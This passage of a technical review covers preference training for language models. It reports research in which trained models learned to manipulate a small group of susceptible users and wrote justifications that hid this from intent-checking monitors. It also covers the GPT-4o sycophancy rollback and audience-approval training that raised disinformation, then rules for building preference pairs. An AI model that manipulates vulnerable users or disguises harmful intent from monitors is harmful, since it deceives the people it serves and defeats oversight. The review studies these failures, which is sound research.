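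In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this least realistic for the therapy setting, where many people would value honest advice, so they divided the users there into two groups. Susceptible users had backgrounds describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded replies that encouraged their problem. The other users' backgrounds described them as independent, and they rewarded sound advice. The policy could read the backgrounds but not the simulator's rating instructions.

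Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with nearly everyone else. In one example, two users had the same history, anger problem and message, and differed only in two listed character traits. The trained model helped one look for the causes of his anger and told the other that his staff and family were to blame.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers argue that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. A model can learn to talk about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny part of its training data. The selection step may add to this effect because the algorithm keeps the top 6.25% of conversations as good examples. If the susceptible 2% gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of those examples.

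But the policy has to be able to recognise these users. If it couldn't, a harmful reply would please 2% of users and displease the other 98%, so the policy would gain little from it. Williams and colleagues tested how strong a clue the policy needs, this time with half the users susceptible. When the only difference in the background was whether the user liked red or blue, the policy learned to use the colour. When the backgrounds and opening messages were identical, the policy could distinguish users only by their next message, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. The 2% result came from the version with explicit descriptions of gullible users, so it doesn't show that a policy could find such a small group from subtle clues.

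### Two attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first added safety data to every round of training. They took pairs from two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and split them into good and bad examples for KTO. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

The safety data improved the model's results on standard tests. In the therapy setting, its score on one sycophancy test fell from 0.14 to 0.06, and its toxicity score fell from 0.12 to 0.04. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that training had made the model safer. The tests also failed to detect the targeted behaviour when 2% of users were susceptible. Scores were about the same as before training, probably because the test questions contain nothing that marks the user as susceptible. Adding descriptions of such users to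 the tests would be an easy improvement, though the researchers expect it would catch only some of the harm.

The second attempt used a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out training conversations it flagged as harmful. The researchers tried five versions, including one that rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed any conversation with an expected rating above 2. Filtering helped in some settings and backfired in others.

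The researchers also asked the trained models to reason in writing before replying, which they had not done during training. The models occasionally wrote openly about exploiting a user's weakness. Far more often, they wrote elaborate arguments that the harmful reply was in the user's interest. A monitor that checks for stated bad intentions would miss most of these cases.

### Were the users built to reward bad behaviour?

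The design of the simulation largely determined the results. Williams and colleagues instructed the susceptible simulated users to reward harmful encouragement, made every booking attempt fail, and arranged for users who took a risk to have a good experience. A policy trained to please these users unsurprisingly learned the behavior they were set up to reward.

They accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They also argue that the 2% result makes the realism of the average user less important, because it is enough for a small minority to reward harmful replies. They expect some users to do this because people like to have their views confirmed, rate a reply before its consequences are clear, and can't see everything the assistant did. Some may also reward bad behaviour on purpose.

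I think this reply successfully defends their claim. The simulated users' instructions determined which responses earned high ratings, but not that safety training would fail so quickly or that adding more of it would help so little. We can't estimate from these experiments how often this would happen in a real product.

Williams and colleagues also cited a study with human evaluators as support, but that evidence now looks weak. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers and argued that RLHF had made wrong answers more convincing. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs may explain a significant part of the findings. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they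 found no evidence for the original claims. Carroll is also one of the manipulation paper's two lead authors.

Simulated users may reward flattery without being told to. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations that people and simulated users had with language models. The simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, and the people were less so. The simulated users also tried harder to form a relationship with the assistant, and kept trying however it responded. The study measured what users wrote, not how they rated replies, but a simulator that flatters the assistant may well rate its replies generously.

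*PRISM-X* also found that more relationship-seeking from human users led to more from the model, but with simulated users the model's relationship-seeking gradually declined. A developer who tests only with simulated users could therefore miss a pattern in which a real user and an assistant reinforce each other's relationship-seeking, and conclude that the model is safer than it is.

### The GPT-4o rollback

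In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

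OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had given a simpler explanation earlier that week in a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's checks failed much as the standard tests did in the manipulation experiments. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release because the user data was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the user data looks good.

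OpenAI found that ChatGPT users' feedback sometimes favoured agreement, though nobody had instructed them to reward it, which supports Williams and colleagues' premise. The evidence for the rest of their argument is weaker, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI said that users' stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect and didn't report that the model had singled out susceptible people.

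The sycophancy in GPT-4o was also general enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days. Harm to a small share of users would be harder to notice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so harm to 2% of them would affect ten million people.

OpenAI's account may also help explain why safety data had so little effect in the experiments. A primary reward signal scores the same replies that users rate, so it can outweigh their approval of a bad one. The added safety examples used other prompts, so nothing offset the susceptible users' ratings.

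### Newer models and other audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a related experiment with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas, who chose between two versions of each text. The researchers then trained the models with SFT on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

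The table shows how often GPT-4o flagged each problem before and after training with the second variant, in per cent.

| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist election messages | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
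| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Disinformation rose 188.6%, the paper's most striking figure, but only from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

El and Zou describe the result as a bargain in which a model gains approval and becomes less honest, but the two changes didn't always occur together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in approval, while Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. The paper's abstract makes the link look stronger than it is by pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

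El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred those from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Text that wins approval from a simulated audience can also win it from real people. But GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of that model's pitches as misleading, so misleading claims can explain only a small part of the preference. Each text was written for the whole audience, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would treat susceptible people differently.

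## Rules for choosing and discarding pairs

To turn scored candidates into a preference dataset, the developer has to decide which ones to pair and which pairs to discard. Projects often borrow their rules for these decisions from one another, and few have tested each rule separately.

### The top score is partly luck

A common rule is to pair the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) used it for a family of open Japanese language models. The model being trained writes four answers to each prompt, and a judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scores them. RLHI's scoring variant does the same with 64 candidates, scored by a reward model.

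More candidates give a better best answer, but they also give the scorer more chances to overrate one. Suppose each candidate's true quality $q$ and the scorer's error $e$ are independent standard normals, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score $s = q + e$ then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 64 standard normal draws averages 2.34, so the top score averages 2.34 × √2, or about 3.3. Since quality and error vary equally,

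$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{s}{2},$$

and only half of the top score, about 1.66, is quality. The truly best candidate would average 2.34. With four candidates, the top score averages 1.46 and its true quality 0.73. Going from 4 to 64 therefore more than doubles the quality of the chosen response, even though the score overstates it by more.

The choice of rejected response determines how reliable the label is. The table continues the example with 64 candidates and the highest-scoring one as the chosen response.

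| Rejected response | Average score gap | Average quality gap | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 6.6 | 3.3 | 0.1% |
| Random | 3.4 | 1.7 | 9% |
| Second-highest score | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% |

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored candidates almost always gives a correct label, but half of the score gap is error. If part of that error is a consistent preference for long answers, the policy will learn to write longer answers as well as better ones. Real scorers can also make rare, very large errors, and the top candidate out of 64 may rank first mostly because of one.

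The rejected response in a pair may not need to be the lowest-scoring one. Pan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, paired responses that were closer in quality. They adapted open Qwen models for legal, tax and news work, and built part of their preference data by having a pool of other models answer the same prompt. A judge compares the answers two at a time, and the answer with the most wins becomes the chosen response. If the answer from the model being trained ranked third or lower, it becomes the rejected response; otherwise, the runner-up does. Using the model's own answer keeps the data partly on-policy. The runner-up pairs are more likely to be mislabeled, but the judge also receives a reference answer, so its errors should be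 smaller than in the example above.

### One strong and one weak source

A developer can avoid scoring by always preferring a large model's answer to a small one's, as Olmo 3's size-based pairs do. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this makes the label too easy to guess from style. Let $p_c$ be the share of the strong model's answers with some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and $p_r$ the share for the weak model. Someone who sees only that feature can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

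$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the shares are 70% and 30%, the accuracy is 70%, and collecting more data doesn't lower it. Overall shares can also hide the problem. If the strong model uses more headings in maths and fewer in coding, the differences may cancel out in the total, but the policy can still learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

Curci and colleagues took the prompts from an Olmo 2 preference dataset, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and generated new answers with fixed pairs of models. The original data raised Olmo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other models also improved with the original data, but pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B made three of them worse and gave the other three little or no gain.

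Length was an obvious clue in some datasets. The chosen answer was longer in 82% of the Qwen3 pairs, compared with 55% of the original ones. The Olmo 2 pairs had almost no length bias but still trained poorly. On maths problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting, not length, separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUROC of 83% for one of these pairs and 100% for another pair of models. (AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so 50% is chance.)

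Mixing nine generators, ranked by their benchmark scores rather than by a judge, helped three of the four models. Gemma 2 2B gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8, but Mistral 7B didn't improve. All four stayed well below their results with judged data, so generator variety alone can't explain those results.

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose best size-based pairs matched judged data on Tülu 3. The two models' answers in that dataset were similar in length, which may have helped, but the Olmo 2 pairs show that equal length isn't enough. Until someone explains the difference, a developer who uses a fixed pair should first test whether a simple classifier can predict the labels from formatting and length, because if it can, the policy probably can too.

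### How large a margin to require

For helpfulness, LLM-jp-4 keeps a pair only if the best answer scores above 6 out of 10 and beats the worst by at least 2 points. Four answers scoring 8, 7, 7 and 5 give a pair. Scores of 9, 9, 8 and 8 don't, because the gap is too small, and scores of 6, 4, 3 and 2 don't, because no answer is good enough to imitate. For safety, the scale runs from 1 to 5, and the best answer must score above 3 and beat the worst by at least 1. After all filtering, about 155,000 pairs remained for the smaller model. Liu and colleagues don't compare these thresholds with others.

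A minimum margin mainly protects against wrong labels. In the example with normal errors, the higher-scoring response is worse 40% of the time at a score gap of 0.5, 16% at a gap of 2, and 2% at a gap of 4. AdaQR's threshold for query rewrites is much more lenient.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, do almost the opposite. They keep the pairs with the smallest gap, but they measure the gap with a language model that has already gone through DPO:

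$$\Delta = \beta\,\big[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-ratio between that model and its version before preference training. A large $\Delta$ means the trained model already clearly favours the chosen response. DPO makes only small updates on such pairs, so Qi and colleagues discard them and keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest $\Delta$.

They then trained Tülu 3 8B on the selected pairs. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores. SDPO is an earlier method that prioritizes pairs with large margins and high reward-model confidence.

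| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest gaps, 10% | SDPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 17.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.1 |

The smallest-gap pairs beat random ones by about a point on each dataset, while SDPO never beat random selection. But a random tenth came close to the full dataset or did better, so much of the reason the data can be cut is that these datasets contain more pairs than DPO needs. Cutting the data hurt reward models more. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% with all pairs to 61.4% with the smallest-gap tenth.

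### Hard examples and wrong labels

Choosing pairs with a large judge margin and choosing pairs with a small implicit reward gap can both work, because the margin indicates how likely the label is to be correct and the gap indicates how much the model still has to learn from the pair. A developer could apply both rules at once to select pairs that are probably labeled correctly and that the model hasn't yet learned.

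A small implicit gap can mean that the example is hard, or that the label is wrong and the model's preference is correct. A filter that uses only the gap can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and a small-gap filter keeps 80% of the wrongly labelled pairs and 6% of the correctly labelled ones. It then keeps about a tenth of the data, and 41% of those pairs are mislabelled. If only 1% of the original labels are wrong, 12% of the pairs it keeps are mislabelled.

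Qi and colleagues' ranking makes this worse because it uses the signed gap. It first selects the pairs with the most negative gaps, where the model most strongly prefers the rejected response. They argue mathematically that a gap of zero is the most informative case, but they assume that negative gaps are rare. One of their tests hints at the problem. Reward models trained on the lowest 5% of SHP scored 62.8% on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 70.1% for the full set. Having less data may explain part of the drop, but there is no random 5% sample to check this against.

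The choice of rule should depend on how accurate the labels are. Small-gap selection suits a dataset whose labels have already passed a reliable check. Ratings from a single simulated user correlate only moderately with people's ratings, so small-gap selection would probably pick out pairs that the simulator mislabeled.

*G-Zero* (2026) is a self-play method that builds pairs from one model's own answers. It also favours smaller quality gaps for DPO, because pairs with a huge gap are too easy for the model to learn much from, and a large gap can pull the policy too far from the reference model.

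### Does the chosen or the rejected response matter more?

Pan and colleagues collected five responses of different quality to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Tülu 3 8B with DPO on different pairs of these responses. The model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
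| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one altered the score by at most 2.9 points. A better chosen response also widens the gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues ran further tests to separate these effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, but a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were held constant.

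Their formula for the best DPO policy, which depends on the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$, suggests why. Two sets of rejected responses can look very different and still give nearly the same policy if they differ only in kinds of text that are rare among the chosen responses. For example, replacing a poor answer with gibberish does little to help the policy learn to write a good one.

A second result covers the case where the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy. When $\beta$ is small, the sigmoid weight in the DPO gradient is close to one half, and the gradient is approximately

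$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

The second average is zero because raising the probability of some of the policy's own responses lowers that of others, and the changes cancel when weighted by how often the policy produces each response. This leaves only the term for the chosen responses, which is the SFT gradient. A more exact version adds a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. The experimental results fit this fairly well. On UltraFeedback, SFT on the chosen responses scored 35.8 and this form of DPO scored 37.6.

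The policy's own samples still helped when mixed with other data. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

This gives developers of simulation pipelines a reason to put more effort into producing good edits, rewrites and replies than into finding worse ones to reject. The evidence has two limits. The large effect appears mainly in a judge model's ratings of chat quality. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the score rose only from 76.5 to 77.4 as the chosen responses improved from low to best. Geng and colleagues also showed that DPO can improve a model even when the chosen responses are worse than its own.

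### Pairs that help one model and harm another

All the rules so far treat a pair's value as a property of the data. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of valuable preference data, measured it for a particular model with an influence function. This takes the gradient of the loss on one pair, $\nabla \ell(d)$, and the average gradient on a validation set, $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$, and multiplies them:

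$$I(d) = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell(d).$$

A positive value means that a training step on the pair should also lower the validation loss.

Zhang and colleagues split 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Only the middle third steadily improved the models. The highest third lowered the loss on held-out pairs at first, then raised it as the models overfitted. The lowest third raised the loss, probably because many of its labels were wrong or ambiguous.

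Calculating influence for 5,000 pairs took ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter model, so the paper replaces it with two faster measures that together take five minutes. One is the implicit reward gap, calculated with the model being trained, after a short warm-up. The other is how much the loss on the pair falls when the model trains on the validation set. The rule keeps pairs in the middle range of both measures.

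On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B beat its SFT version 78.4% of the time after training on all pairs and 87.1% after training on the 64% that the rule selected. Filtering to the same size with a reward model gave 83.8%, and filtering by GPT-4's scores gave 81.1%. For Qwen3 8B, the selected pairs raised the win rate from 63.9% to 71.5%, while GPT-4 filtering made almost no difference (63.8%).

Qi and colleagues, by contrast, calculated gaps with three different model pairs and got similar results from each selection. They take this as evidence that hard examples are hard for every model, but they compared the final scores, not the selected pairs. Zhang and colleagues did compare the selections, and found more overlap within a model family than between families. A dataset filtered for one model is probably a reasonable starting point for a closely related model, but the gap calculation takes little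 enough compute that it can be repeated.

### Length limits and poor prompts

LLM-jp-4 drops a pair if one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so it keeps answers of 300 and 450 tokens but drops answers of 300 and 500. Olmo 3 limits the difference to 100 tokens, which is stricter for long answers and looser for short ones. Answers of 20 and 60 tokens, for example, would pass Olmo 3's limit but fail LLM-jp-4's. The filter matters more in LLM-jp-4 because its DPO loss, unlike Olmo 3's, doesn't correct for length.

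Neither limit checks which answer is longer. If every chosen answer were 40% longer than the rejected one, every pair would pass the ratio test and the policy would still learn to write longer answers. A developer should also check that the chosen answer is longer in about half of the pairs. Curci and colleagues corrected the loss for length and still got poor results from pairs with a strong length bias, so that correction doesn't replace the check. A length limit does the most damage when the user complained about length. If a simulated user cuts a 400-word email to 100 words, the preference is clear, but LLM-jp-4's rule would discard the pair.

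RIP, RLHI's filter for poor prompts, treats a short, low-scoring rejected response as a sign of a bad prompt, because even a capable model sometimes gives a short or useless answer to a vague or incomplete one. This conflicts with rules that favor large score margins. RIP may discard a pair scored 8 and 2, despite its large margin, because the rejected response scored so low. It may also discard clear but difficult questions, which a model sometimes gets badly wrong, and questions whose correct answer is short. Quality filtering provided most of RLHI's gain, but the reported figures don't separate RIP's contribution from the reward-model filter's.

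### Keeping the judge apart from the generator

Self-preference is a judge model's bias towards answers from its own model family. Suppose two answers are equally good, the judge's error on each has a standard deviation of 1, and the answer from its own family gets a bonus of 0.5. That answer then wins 64% of the time instead of 50%.

Preference leakage affects evaluation when a policy learns from one model's text and a related model later judges the policy, because the judge may reward a style similar to its own. The developer then sees an improvement that users might not notice. Curci and colleagues list similarity between judge and generator among the known biases of judge models, citing a 2025 paper that named the leakage problem, but their experiments don't measure leakage.

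Thomson's rule addresses self-preference by excluding the judge's model family from the pool of models that write the answers. Chen and colleagues adopted it as a precaution and don't say how much it changed the labels. In another part of their data, where the questions come from legal and other expert documents, the judge also receives the source document, so it can check an answer against the text instead of relying on how convincing it sounds.

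LLM-jp-4 has less separation because its judge, gpt-oss-120b, also wrote most of the answers used for SFT. All four candidates for a pair come from the model being trained, so the judge can't favour one generator over another, but it may prefer the candidate that most resembles its own writing. The final chat evaluation used GPT-5.4, which comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b, so some preference leakage is also possible there.

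A judge related to the generator may also miss the same errors as the generator, as the Gemini judge may have done with Gemini's rewrites in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment. This is a good reason to use unrelated models for writing, judging and final testing. Suh and colleagues used unrelated models for judging and final testing.

The table lists the rules with their costs and the evidence for each.

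| Rule | What it removes | What it may wrongly discard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair highest with lowest score | Middle-ranked answers | Subtle contrasts between good answers | Moderate; a random rejected answer did about as well |
| Avoid a single strong–weak model pair | Labels that style gives away | Cheap data that works for some models | Mixed; Curci and Geng and their colleagues disagree |
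| Require a good chosen answer | Prompts with no answer worth imitating | Hard prompts | Strong for chosen quality in chat; weak for any exact cutoff |
| Require a minimum score margin | Near-ties with unreliable labels | Hard but correctly labelled pairs | Weak; LLM-jp-4's thresholds are untested |
| Keep the smallest implicit gaps | Pairs a trained model already orders correctly | Clear, correctly labelled examples | Moderate on curated data; about a point better than random |
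| Keep the middle range for the model being trained | Likely noise and pairs that cause overfitting | Some hard or highly informative pairs | Moderate; gains on several model families |
| Limit the length difference | Pairs where length may decide the label | Corrections about length | Moderate; Olmo 3 gained after reinforcement learning |
| RIP | Prompts with short or low-scoring rejected answers | Hard questions and short correct answers | Suggestive; tested together with another filter |
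| Keep the judge's family out of the pool | Answers the judge may favour | Good answers from that family | Plausible; benefit of the rule not isolated |
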